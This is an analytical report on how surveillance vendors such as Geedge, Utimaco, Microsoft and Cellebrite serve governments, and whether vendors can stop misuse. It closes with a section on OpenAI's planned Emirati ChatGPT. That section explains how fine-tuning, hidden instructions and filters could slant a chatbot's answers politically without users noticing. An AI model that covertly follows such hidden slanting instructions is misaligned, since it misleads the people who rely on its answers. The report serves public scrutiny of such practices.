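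InterSecLab, a digital security research group, analysed Geedge's surveillance technology in its report *The Internet Coup*. It found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one unidentified country, and had built similar systems in Xinjiang and other parts of China.

Fang Binxing, an academic known as the father of China's Great Firewall, co-founded Geedge in 2018 and is its chief scientist, according to Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025). The company works closely with Mesalab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that studies network traffic analysis. Its revenue was modest, growing from $11.1 million in 2018 to $18.5 million in 2021, according to Justice For Myanmar's earlier report, *The Myanmar junta’s partners in digital surveillance and censorship*. Fang has said he founded Geedge in response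 to a government policy encouraging Chinese companies to invest abroad. These close ties to the state do not establish that Beijing decides what Geedge's foreign customers block.

### How the gateway sorts traffic

Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway. Internet providers install it in their data centres, where it looks inside each packet of data passing through as well as at the address, a technique called deep packet inspection. Encryption hides the content of most packets, but traffic from a particular app still tends to have recognisable patterns, which Geedge's engineers record as "signatures". The gateway also uses machine learning to classify traffic, according to a summary of InterSecLab's report by Lantern, an online database of machine-generated notes on censorship.

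Geedge advertises that the gateway can allow or deny more than 1,000 applications. A government can block an app, slow it down or just log who uses it, and set different rules for each region. Lantern's notes on the Kazakh files describe a setting that limits rules to the capital, Astana, and a single internet provider. The developer decides what the product can recognise and the customer decides what to do about it, as with the search categories in a Hikvision camera. In Myanmar, Geedge also took part in the customer's decisions.

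### Kazakhstan and Ethiopia

Kazakhstan appears to have been Geedge's first foreign customer. Its government had wanted to read encrypted traffic for years, and in 2015 and 2019 it told internet users to install a state security certificate that would have let it do so. The first attempt stalled because people would have had to install the certificate by hand on every device, and Google, Mozilla and Apple resisted the second. Geedge's relationship with the country began around that time, according to The Diplomat's *Did Kazakhstan Import a Commercialized Version of China’s Great Firewall?* (2025).

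A leaked image dated 16 October 2020 lists network addresses for a national centre and 17 other cities running three Geedge products. That suggests central control, but the list does not identify who ran the system day to day. Kazakhstan's AI and foreign ministries deny that the country works with Geedge or has adopted a version of the Great Firewall, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan*. The digital ministry told Tengrinews.kz that the reports do "not correspond to reality". But Amnesty International obtained separate records of Geedge shipments to Kazakhstan, which make the denials hard to accept.

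Geedge started work in Ethiopia around 2021, after war had broken out in the Tigray region. InterSecLab's researchers said the government used the system to detect and respond to social unrest, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The Globe and Mail reported that Geedge's partners there include the mobile operator Safaricom.

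Lantern (2026) describes a July 2023 document reporting that the Ethiopian customer had unblocked YouTube and four other apps. Traffic then surged, and equipment at one site sent out alerts. The Ethiopian government was therefore deciding for itself what to block, while Geedge staff recorded the technical effects. According to Lantern, the number of connections the system logged per second across 11 sites rose from 728,000 to 1,383,000 between March and July 2024. At that volume, the records must cover many people whom nobody suspects of anything.

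### Myanmar

The fullest record is of Geedge's sale to Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021. The customer was the National Cyber Security Center, an agency of the transport and communications ministry. Justice For Myanmar, a covert activist group that investigates the army's business partners, reconstructed the sale from the leaked documents.

Geedge began with a trial from June to November 2022. Its technicians visited the agency and a state telephone company, surveyed the network, installed equipment and gave the agency's engineers two days of training. In July they demonstrated how to block 12 virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship, and then added paid services such as NordVPN and ProtonVPN. They also showed how to slow YouTube down. In October they presented controls that the agency had asked for, covering Viber voice calls and Psiphon,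 another such tool for avoiding censorship.

The agency bought software licences in April 2024, and at the end of May the junta began blocking VPNs across the country. By then, Geedge's equipment was going into 26 data centres belonging to 13 telecommunications companies. The agency's staff controlled it from two command centres, in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw.

The local companies did some of the physical work. On 29 April 2024, Mytel, a mobile operator part-owned by the army, had network trouble, and its engineers disconnected some links from the new equipment without warning anyone. They lost control of their traffic, and the agency's staff came to Mytel's offices the next day to fix the problem.

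The leak also contains a list of 55 apps to block as a priority, including Signal and popular VPNs. Justice For Myanmar says that Geedge provided the list to the junta. If so, Geedge suggested what to block as well as supplying the tool to block it. The junta could still have rejected the suggestions, and the list may have been a reply to an earlier request. Justice For Myanmar also says that Geedge built custom features, including keyword filters, from the junta's "wish-list". If both claims are right, the company and the junta each had a part in designing the product and choosing its targets.

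### Support after installation

Geedge's proposal to the ministry included a three-year warranty, with monthly system updates and Geedge technicians in Myanmar. After that, the ministry was expected to buy a support package that included two engineers on site.

These services help show how far Geedge was involved. VPN developers change their software to avoid detection, so a firewall would gradually let more VPNs through if nobody updated its list of signatures. Each monthly update helps the junta keep people from reading banned news or using Signal, and Geedge decides each month whether to provide it. In Britain, by contrast, the police kept using an old version of Cognitec's software when a newer one might have reduced the harm.

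Geedge also could not plausibly claim that it didn't foresee how its customer would behave. Its trial in Myanmar began 16 months after the coup, when the army's killings and mass arrests were common knowledge. Justice For Myanmar argues that the company may have aided and abetted crimes against humanity, and that its support staff strengthen the case, though it calls the case preliminary and says it needs further investigation. The evidence of what Geedge knew is strong, but the published documents do not connect the gateway to a particular arrest or killing.

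Accounts of how Geedge provides support differ. Global Voices, citing InterSecLab, says the system relies on employees in China to manage it remotely. Justice For Myanmar thinks the network connecting Myanmar's data centres to the command centres is probably cut off from the internet. Both could be true if Geedge works differently in different countries, and an isolated network would help explain why Myanmar's support package included engineers on site.

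Investcom, which owns the Myanmar telecommunications company ATOM, told Justice For Myanmar that ATOM does not carry out unlawful mass surveillance, but would not confirm or deny that other companies' systems were present. Frontiir, an internet provider with investment from British, Norwegian and Danish development funds, denied having Geedge equipment. Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab both concluded that the denial was false because the leak includes a diagram of the equipment in Frontiir's Yangon data centre.

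### Pakistan's two firewalls

In Pakistan, Geedge replaced the Canadian company Sandvine. Sandvine had supplied the technology for a Web Monitoring System, which the telecommunications regulator put out to tender in 2018 to search for keywords and block "immoral" content. The keyword search did not really work, but the system could block websites, according to slides for Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), a year-long investigation of surveillance in Pakistan.

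Sandvine left the country in 2023, and Geedge replaced it. Global Voices attributes the departure to pressure from American sanctions, though the United States did not put Sandvine on its trade blacklist until February 2024. This time the regulator held no public tender. Media reports suggest the government took an initial five billion rupees, about $18 million, from a research and development fund.

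Geedge reused some of Sandvine's equipment in the early version of the new firewall. A Hamson, a Pakistani firm that had imported Sandvine products, helped install and maintain it. The regulator runs the system itself. The firewall can block VPNs and individual websites. It can also use Pakistan's national identity database to link a website visit to a phone and SIM card, which could help the authorities find a particular reader.

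A Geedge status page from 8 December 2023 showed the firewall at four points in the network, with 650,000 web addresses on its list. The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* (2025), a Reuters report, says that Pakistan is "currently" blocking about 650,000 links. That number probably comes from the status page, in which case it was almost two years old when the report came out.

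### Pakistan's phone interception system

Pakistan taps phones with the Lawful Intercept Management System, which is unrelated to Geedge. Utimaco, a German company, makes the software that extracts data from the phone companies' networks. Datafusion, based in the United Arab Emirates, supplies the monitoring centres where officials read it. An official who enters a phone number can get the person's calls, text messages and location. The system also records which websites the person visits, but not what they read there if the connection is encrypted, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025).

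Telecommunications companies must install the system to operate in Pakistan. It must be able to monitor 2 per cent of people in the country at once, or more than four million. Headlines about Pakistan spying on millions rely on this figure, but it is a capacity, not a count of people under surveillance. Nobody outside the security services seems to know how many people are actually monitored.

The system came to light through a lawsuit that Bushra Bibi, the wife of the former prime minister Imran Khan, filed in Islamabad after someone leaked her private calls online. The defence ministry and the intelligence agencies told the court that they could not tap phones. But the telecommunications regulator admitted under questioning that it had ordered the phone companies to install the system for "designated agencies".

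Pakistani law requires a warrant for this kind of interception, although intelligence officers above a certain rank have not needed one since 2024. Amnesty says the court records show that the agencies never obtained a warrant. Someone who works in telecommunications told Amnesty that the companies "cannot refuse" a request from the military.

Many democracies also require phone companies to make interception possible, and it is legitimate for police to listen to a kidnapper's calls with a judge's permission. In Pakistan, officials can enter a phone number to intercept without asking a judge. Utimaco's software would work in much the same way in either case, so the customer's legal system matters more here than any setting the developer chose. Utimaco could have learned a lot about the risk by finding out whether Pakistani agencies obtained warrants.

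### What the suppliers said

Amnesty traced the equipment through shipping records, and the leak added details about the newer firewall. The table lists the main suppliers and what they told Amnesty or journalists.

| Supplier | What it provided | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sandvine, Canada (now AppLogic Networks) | Technology for the first firewall | It has grievance mechanisms to prevent misuse |
| Geedge Networks, China | The second firewall | None |
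| Niagara Networks, United States | Equipment that taps fibre cables | It follows American export rules and does not know its end users |
| Thales, France | Software that enforces Geedge's licences | Geedge's software does not need it to function |
| New H3C, China | Servers | None |
| Utimaco, Germany | Interception software | It answered early questions but not the findings |
| Datafusion, United Arab Emirates | Monitoring centres | It sells only to law enforcement and does not make the interception software |

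Niagara's answer is believable, because a company that sells ordinary network equipment through dealers may well lose track of it. But a company that does not know its customers cannot check how they use its equipment. It is also unclear what Niagara sold for the second firewall. Amnesty International reports in *Sombras de control* (2025), its summary of the investigation, that American companies provided technology for the 2023 upgrade, but in its slides it reports that Pakistan reused Niagara equipment from the first system. If all the Niagara equipment in the second firewall was reused, the company may have had no chance to refuse the sale.

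The dispute over Thales is partly about words. Geedge uses Thales's Sentinel program to put a time limit on a customer's access. Amnesty says in its slides that Geedge's machines will not operate without Sentinel, while Thales says that Sentinel contributes nothing to the surveillance. Both can be right, because software that doesn't technically need a licence check to work will still not start without a valid licence if its maker has added one. Sentinel could therefore be necessary to run Geedge's copies in Pakistan without inspecting anyone's traffic. Thales contributed much less than Geedge did, but its program helped Geedge to get paid.

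AppLogic's grievance mechanisms would be of little use to somebody in Pakistan who does not know that the firewall has singled them out, and would do nothing about equipment that another company has taken over. Datafusion's assurance that it sells only to law enforcement offers little protection, because the users of its monitoring centres in this case include military intelligence officers who had no warrants.

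Germany's and Canada's export control offices acknowledged Amnesty's letters but did not answer the questions. The German government also refused to tell parliament about any export licences for Utimaco and Datafusion.

### What one customer passes on to the next

Geedge uses some of the same software in China and abroad. Lantern's notes describe engineers comparing how the same app-identification program performs in Ethiopia, Xinjiang and Fujian, a province on China's south-east coast. A fix for one site could therefore benefit the others. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* says foreign customers can use software updates to "inherit" functions that Geedge first tested in China.

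Cyber Narrator is one product that could spread this way. In Xinjiang, Geedge has tested it as a way to study people's habits and map their relationships from their contacts, online groups and browsing. The Xinjiang project can also send an alert when a chosen person enters an area, changes a SIM card or makes an international call. Myanmar's package also included Cyber Narrator, but there it is described more narrowly, as a way to find the servers that people use to avoid the firewall. The shared name does not prove that Myanmar got the relationship maps, though an update could presumably add them.

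InterSecLab found that Geedge also sent data back to China, sharing information about its customers' internet users with students at Mesalab. A government that bought the system to control its own network may therefore have given foreign researchers a view of its citizens' traffic. The published accounts contain better evidence of this sharing, and of the common software, than of a specific lesson learned in one foreign country and applied in another.

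The Jamestown Foundation argues that buyers also adopt Beijing's idea of how governments should run the internet. They may do so over time, but the idea was hardly new to them. Kazakhstan had twice tried to intercept encrypted traffic, and Pakistan already had a Canadian firewall.

### How strong the evidence is

InterSecLab received the files around December 2024 and spent ten months checking and analysing them with its partners, according to Anonymous Network Community's *The Internet Coup* (2025), a summary of the report with the same title. The leak is now public, and others have studied it. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6.9 million website domains from the files, and DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* (2025) reconstructs the system from more than 7,000 files. Both treat the material as genuine. Events outside the leak are also consistent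 with it. Users across Myanmar lost access to VPNs a month after the date on the licence purchase, and shipping records from Pakistan show a Chinese state firm sending servers that look like those in Geedge's screenshots.

The files are weaker evidence about the present. The Myanmar documents run to August 2024, and the most detailed published account of Pakistan's firewall describes it as of December 2023. Internal documents can also be exaggerated, since a customer demonstration shows what a product can do under favorable conditions. The files reveal little about what officials did with the names the system produced.

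The documents and users' experience firmly establish that Myanmar's junta blocked apps. Geedge's product can also connect internet activity to a phone's location in real time, which would help soldiers find someone. But the arrests that Justice For Myanmar describes mostly have other explanations. It cites nearly 1,500 arrests for posts against the junta on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram, but a news report had already given that total in February 2024, three months before the junta began its nationwide VPN block. It also describes how the Norwegian company Telenor gave customers' data to the junta after the coup. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK linked such data, which Telenor could supply from its own records without a Chinese gateway, to the arrest and execution of two democracy activists.

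The evidence for Ethiopia also does not establish an individual case. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia government weaponizing digital tools to silence critics* reports that state agencies and the federal police use deep packet inspection to follow people's internet traffic, calls and messages. This is consistent with what Geedge sold, but it does not show that the police used Geedge's product. For Kazakhstan, the documents show that equipment was in particular cities, but not whom it affected.

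Surveillance of individuals is better documented in Pakistan, but the clearest evidence there concerns the German and Emirati phone-surveillance system. A journalist told Amnesty that after he published a story on corruption, officials asked people he had spoken to why he had called them. They even questioned people he had contacted on WhatsApp, which encrypts its calls and messages. The authorities may have learned of those contacts from the phone-surveillance system, Geedge's firewall or an informer, and he had no way to find out which.

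## Whether a vendor can stop a government using its system

In 2025 two companies stopped serving part of a foreign government because of how it was using their products. Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, and Cellebrite, an Israeli company, stopped some Serbian agencies from using its tools for extracting data from phones. Israel's 2021 Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon reportedly forbids those two companies from doing the same.

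To enforce its terms against a government, a vendor first has to find out how the government is using the product. It also needs a contractual right to object, a technical way to cut off access and a willingness to lose the customer. Geedge could have stopped updating Myanmar's firewall at any time but was apparently unwilling to.

### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. Its own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it classed as suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The unit then began moving intercepted calls to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which had room for the calls of millions of people. This account comes from +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli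 intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation conducted with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The reporters spoke to 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

According to the documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of other army units buy Microsoft's cloud services, so outsiders can't tell how much of this data was intercepted calls. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but didn't have a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing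 attacks.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft knew. Its engineers worked with the unit daily to build a separate, customised area within Azure. An intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the files were, but could easily guess because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio. Microsoft said that it had not known about the surveillance, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes.

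### What Microsoft could and could not see

In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken the company's terms. In August, after the newspaper reports, it began a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

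Microsoft relied on its standard terms of service, which prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so it did not have to show that the unit had broken Israeli law. Its rules for AI customers also require human oversight and access controls.

The reviewers did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their content in this kind of investigation. They worked instead from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not reach under its privacy commitments, so Microsoft learned what was on its own servers partly from a newspaper. The promise is sensible, since no hospital or bank would use a cloud whose owner looked through its files, but in this case it protected the unit's privacy to the detriment of the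 people on the recordings.

Microsoft could still have found out sooner, since much of the paperwork used in the second review presumably existed during the first. Human Rights Watch argues in *Palestine* (2025) that years of reporting on Israel's occupation had given the company ample reason to examine these contracts more closely.

IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from an institute that studies business and human rights, suggests that the first review failed because the best-informed people disclosed the least. Some of the engineers in Israel had served in Unit 8200 themselves. The head of Microsoft Israel has since left, and the subsidiary now reports to Microsoft France. EFF, an American digital rights group, complained in 2026 that the public had to infer a connection between this departure and the investigation.

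Microsoft's follow-up plans suggest that it saw a similar problem. In its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promised to review how it manages foreign security clearances. An employee who holds such a clearance may be unable to tell head office what a military customer is doing. Microsoft also promised stricter checks before national security contracts, regular reviews when circumstances change, clearer guidance for staff and a channel for anonymous concerns.

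### What the withdrawal changed

Smith did not name the unit that lost access, but the Guardian's sources identified it as Unit 8200. Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, and helps Israel defend its networks. Hossam Nasr, a former employee who campaigns against the contracts, called the decision an unprecedented win but said it covered only "a small subset of services". SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports that the Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would prevent the surveillance from moving to one of them.

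Davies and Abraham (2025), citing intelligence sources, reported in *Israel/OPT* that the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August investigation and that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to their questions. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army.

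A US criminal case casts some doubt on that assurance. Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan, is accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the evidence includes six recordings of calls on his phone lines that day. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, gave copies to the FBI. In a document for the FBI, a Shin Bet representative wrote that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them, according to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026). The defence has asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies, and no ruling had been reported by mid-October 2026.

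If the document is accurate, the unit did not get everything out in time. The official may still have been right about current operations, because a year-old recording that matters a great deal to a court can be of little use to an officer planning a raid. Microsoft's decision probably disrupted the surveillance for a while and caused Israel to lose some files, but nobody has shown that it reduced the number of Palestinians whose calls the army records.

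### Cellebrite's suspension in Serbia

Cellebrite sells tools that let police unlock a phone and copy its contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International accused the Serbian police and intelligence service of using them on the phones of a journalist and an activist. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025) reported in *Cellebrite suspends Serbia as a customer over alleged use of its technology* that officers then installed spyware, which Amnesty named NoviSpy, on the unlocked phones. Cellebrite did not supply the spyware, but its product made installing it easier.

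On 25 February 2025 Cellebrite (2025) announced that it had investigated each claim and stopped the "relevant customers" from using its products. It cited the conditions in its end-user agreement. According to heise online's *After Amnesty's accusations*, it did not name the agencies or detail its findings. Cellebrite said only that it had "found it appropriate" to stop the use, but some outlets went further. bne IntelliNews' *Cellebrite halts product use in Serbia after Amnesty warns over digital surveillance*, for example, reported that the company had affirmed Amnesty's findings.

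Bad publicity alone had not changed the agencies' behaviour. SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025) reports that on 25 December 2024, after Amnesty's report came out, police detained a student activist who had tried to attend a ruling party rally in Belgrade, and that Amnesty later found traces of Cellebrite's tool on the student's phone. Amnesty also found at least two more cases, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Serbia* describes as a sign that the security services expected no consequences.

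Cellebrite's technical means of stopping a customer are less clear than Microsoft's. The Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation's *Cellebrite suspends services to Serbia after confirming its technology was misused* (2025) reports that the company has access to its technology in Serbia, which would allow it to check how customers use the tools or to disable them. Even if it could not disable the tools remotely, Cellebrite could stop sending updates. Phone-unlocking tools depend on security flaws, and Amnesty found that police had opened the student's phone through a flaw the phone's maker did not yet know about. Phone makers keep repairing such flaws, so a tool that no longer receives updates gradually stops working on newer phones.

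An old copy of phone-unlocking software would still work on older phones after the vendor stopped selling it. Cellebrite announced in 2021 that it would stop selling to Russia, but the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in 2022 that Russian investigators were still using its products. A suspension also leaves police with the data they have already copied and any spyware they have installed.

The company has not acted so openly everywhere. In January 2026 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that Jordanian authorities had used Cellebrite's tools on activists' phones. In February it reported finding traces of the tools on a phone that Kenyan police had taken from Boniface Mwangi, an activist and politician. Cellebrite did not announce a suspension in either country at the time, and told the news site TechCrunch that these cases were not comparable to Serbia's.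 The cases may differ, since Amnesty had found spyware on the Serbian phones as well as signs of extraction. But because Cellebrite hasn't published the findings of its Serbian investigation, outsiders can't tell how much evidence it requires before suspending a customer, or whether it treats some customers more leniently than others.

In *Serbia* (2025), Amnesty International welcomed the suspension but called for a halt to all exports of surveillance and phone forensics technology to Serbia until the country has effective independent oversight. Such a halt would spare vendors from having to detect misuse after the sale, which Cellebrite seems to have done only with Amnesty's help.

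### The Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract, worth about $1.2 billion, to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported the contract's terms, based on leaked finance ministry documents. The contract bars the companies from suspending or withdrawing the service, or restricting how Israeli agencies and military units use it, even when a use breaks the companies' own terms of service. If they do, they could face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract.

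Another reported clause applies when a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company is then supposed to pay the Israeli government an amount that identifies the court's country by its telephone code. For the United States, whose code is +1, the payment would be 1,000 shekels.

Both companies denied evading their legal obligations, and Google called the idea "categorically wrong". Israel's finance ministry also denied that it makes companies break the law. These denials mostly concern the secret signal. On the ban on suspension, Google has said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. That could be true even if the leak is accurate, because a contract can require a customer to follow rules and also prevent the vendor from suspending the customer for breaking them, in which case the rules have little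 force.

Israeli officials had worried about a cutoff for years. In a 2022 legal opinion, the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations might lead to orders to "prevent or restrict services" to Israel, according to +972 Magazine. The Nimbus clauses would protect Israel against a decision like Microsoft's, but not against a binding court order in a country where the data is stored.

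Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, but the Guardian's sources said that its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. It did not win the larger contract, but it kept the right to suspend services. If Unit 8200 did transfer its recordings to Amazon under the Nimbus terms, Microsoft's enforcement led the unit to a company that had reportedly given up that right.

### Hosted services and systems the buyer runs

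A vendor has the most control when the system runs on its own servers, as Azure does. Even so, Microsoft saw only part of what the Israeli military was doing. It acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use software on their own machines or what Israel's defence ministry does on other companies' clouds, and that its reviews covered neither. When a police force buys cameras and keeps the recordings in its own command centre, the vendor can see and switch off even less.

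| Product | What the vendor can usually see | What it can stop | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage and AI on the vendor's servers | Bills, storage volumes and which services the customer uses | Access, almost immediately | Any copies it made beforehand |
| Software on the buyer's machines | Little, unless the software reports back or the vendor's staff work on site | Updates, support and licence renewals | Perhaps a working old version, and all the data |
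| Cameras and recorders the buyer owns | Almost nothing, if the network is closed | Firmware updates, repairs and spare parts | Working cameras and their footage |

Huawei's cameras in Serbia, for example, would probably keep recording if the company ended its support. The categories can overlap, because a vendor may build a licence check into software that runs on the buyer's machines, as Geedge did with Thales's Sentinel program. A developer could use the same mechanism to enforce a rule against mass surveillance, if its licences expired often enough and it was willing to let them lapse.

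Governments can respond by avoiding hosted services. One source told +972 Magazine that moving the data to Azure had cost Unit 8200 significantly more than buying its own servers would have. Other sources said the military's servers could not hold all the data, but an army could presumably buy more. The stated limits on a hosted product, including those OpenAI has set for government versions of ChatGPT, may therefore have the least effect on the governments that can most easily build or buy a substitute.

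### The case against a foreign off-switch

In *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services*, Bet Levi (2025) calls the decision unprecedented and says it raises questions about the Israeli army's dependence on American technology companies during a war. Any importing government could raise the same concern about a foreign vendor, and some German politicians already do about Palantir. A foreign company may act because of protests at its headquarters or pressure from its own government, and it may misunderstand a threat that the importing state knows well. If the company is wrong, people in the importing country bear the consequences and cannot vote out its executives.

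Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, takes these objections seriously but still thinks vendors can be a useful check. Security agencies that have just failed to prevent an attack have strong reasons to collect as much as they can, and courts in many democracies tend to defer to them, which leaves few institutions able to refuse. The argument from democratic control is also weaker for Unit 8200 than for the German police, because the Palestinians it recorded in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in the Israeli elections that could, in principle, end the surveillance.

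Berger is less sure that companies know which uses to object to. If Microsoft objects to storing intercepted calls on Azure, it is unclear whether it should also object when the same unit analyses them in Excel. He warns that security agencies may avoid foreign providers if sudden cutoffs become common, and suggests that companies publish clear policies in advance. He also raises the possibility of giving the US government a say in such decisions. That would make the vendor more accountable, but only to Washington, so it would do little to reassure an importing government.

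Vendors also have commercial reasons not to cut off a government customer. In 2023 Microsoft expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. A government can also punish a vendor in ways that go beyond taking its business elsewhere. When the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Trump administration designated it a supply-chain risk, which IHRB describes as effectively a blacklisting from military contracts. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, although another court had found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A foreign government would have fewer ways to punish a vendor than the vendor's own government does, but it can still exclude the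 company from the next tender or write the next contract as Israel reportedly wrote Nimbus.

Better procedures could address some of the importing state's concerns. Microsoft gave the Israeli ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. A contract could guarantee that opportunity, name an independent reviewer and let the customer copy evidence for pending trials before the service ends. Such a clause might have saved the original recordings in the al-Muhtadi case. But a notice period long enough to protect evidence would also give a surveillance unit time to move its whole archive to another provider.

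## A version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates

In February 2026 Semafor reported that OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was helping to build a version of the chatbot for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Unlike a face recognition system, which gives police a name and a score, a chatbot gives them written answers, so whoever shapes it can influence how it describes a protest or a prisoner. Its developer can also retrain it to answer differently. There is no documented police use of the Emirati version, but the limits OpenAI has published for such versions would also apply if a security agency became the customer.

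### The project with G42

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, identified OpenAI's partner as G42, an AI conglomerate whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the fine-tuned version of ChatGPT was meant for government use. It was expected to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content.

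The most serious claim is also the least supported: one unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed to it, and the two sides were still working out the details.

The UAE is also a source of investment and data centres for OpenAI. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion when the story appeared. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the country will host a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers and invest in similar projects in the United States. A company that wants a customer's money and data centres will find it harder to refuse that customer's requests.

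Ordinary ChatGPT was to stay available in the UAE, changed only where Emirati law prohibits certain content. OpenAI planned to tell users when they ran into such a restriction. In Semafor's hypothetical example, someone who asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request violates local law.

### What has happened since

Four days after the Semafor story, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that Inception, a G42 company, would build AI tools for the emirate's government, starting with procurement and staffing. On 2 November 2026, Altman came to Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the agreements. In the government project, officials use OpenAI's models to check permit and certificate applications against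 regulations converted into a form the models can read. A pilot is already running on food imports. Officials make the final decisions, and each assessment can be traced to a rule.

An importer whose cheese fails the check could therefore, in principle, find out which regulation it broke. A political slant from fine-tuning would be much harder to trace, because no single rule would contain it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and G42 have finished, changed or dropped the version that Semafor described. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, the state news agency's account of the November deals in Gulf News, mentions neither a fine-tuned ChatGPT nor the police. It does mention a five-year agreement between OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary to spread AI in government, business and education, which could easily include a fine-tuned ChatGPT. In *OpenAI deal to cut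 Abu Dhabi government processing times*, Essaid (2026) reports that a senior official dated the partnership to early 2026. That fits Semafor's timing but does not show that the two projects are the same. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* notes that the "AI-native" government Abu Dhabi talks about consists of a single pilot so far.

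### Three ways to change what a chatbot answers

Suppose an official asks a chatbot to summarise a foreign report about a jailed critic of the government. There are at least three ways to make the summary more favourable to the government.

To fine-tune a model, engineers collect sample questions and preferred answers, then adjust its internal numbers until it tends to answer that way. The effect spreads to questions outside the samples, which makes fine-tuning useful but hard to predict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. Semafor reports that OpenAI adapts a finished model for local markets because building a new one would cost too much. A government could supply the samples, but OpenAI would have to agree to the result because its customers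 cannot retrain its models independently.

A simpler method is to put hidden instructions, such as "present government policy favourably", before the official's question. OpenAI ranks these instructions by who wrote them. Only OpenAI can write what it calls system messages. A customer that builds its own application on OpenAI's models writes developer messages, which rank lower but still override the user's requests. The user may not know that either kind of message exists.

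A filter is separate software that checks questions or answers and blocks some of them. For example, it could block every request that contains the critic's name without changing the model.

| Method | Who could use it | What the official would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI, perhaps with samples from the government | Nothing |
| Instructions | OpenAI in any product, and the government or G42 in an application of their own | Nothing, unless the chatbot reveals them |
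| Filter | Whoever runs the application | A refusal or a missing answer |

The UAE might not need a fine-tuned model to get answers that follow a political line. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that users and developers can override with an explicit instruction. A ministry with its own application could write that instruction in an afternoon, provided it did not break one of OpenAI's firmer rules. Fine-tuning would probably give more consistent results, and it may matter more for dialect than for politics.

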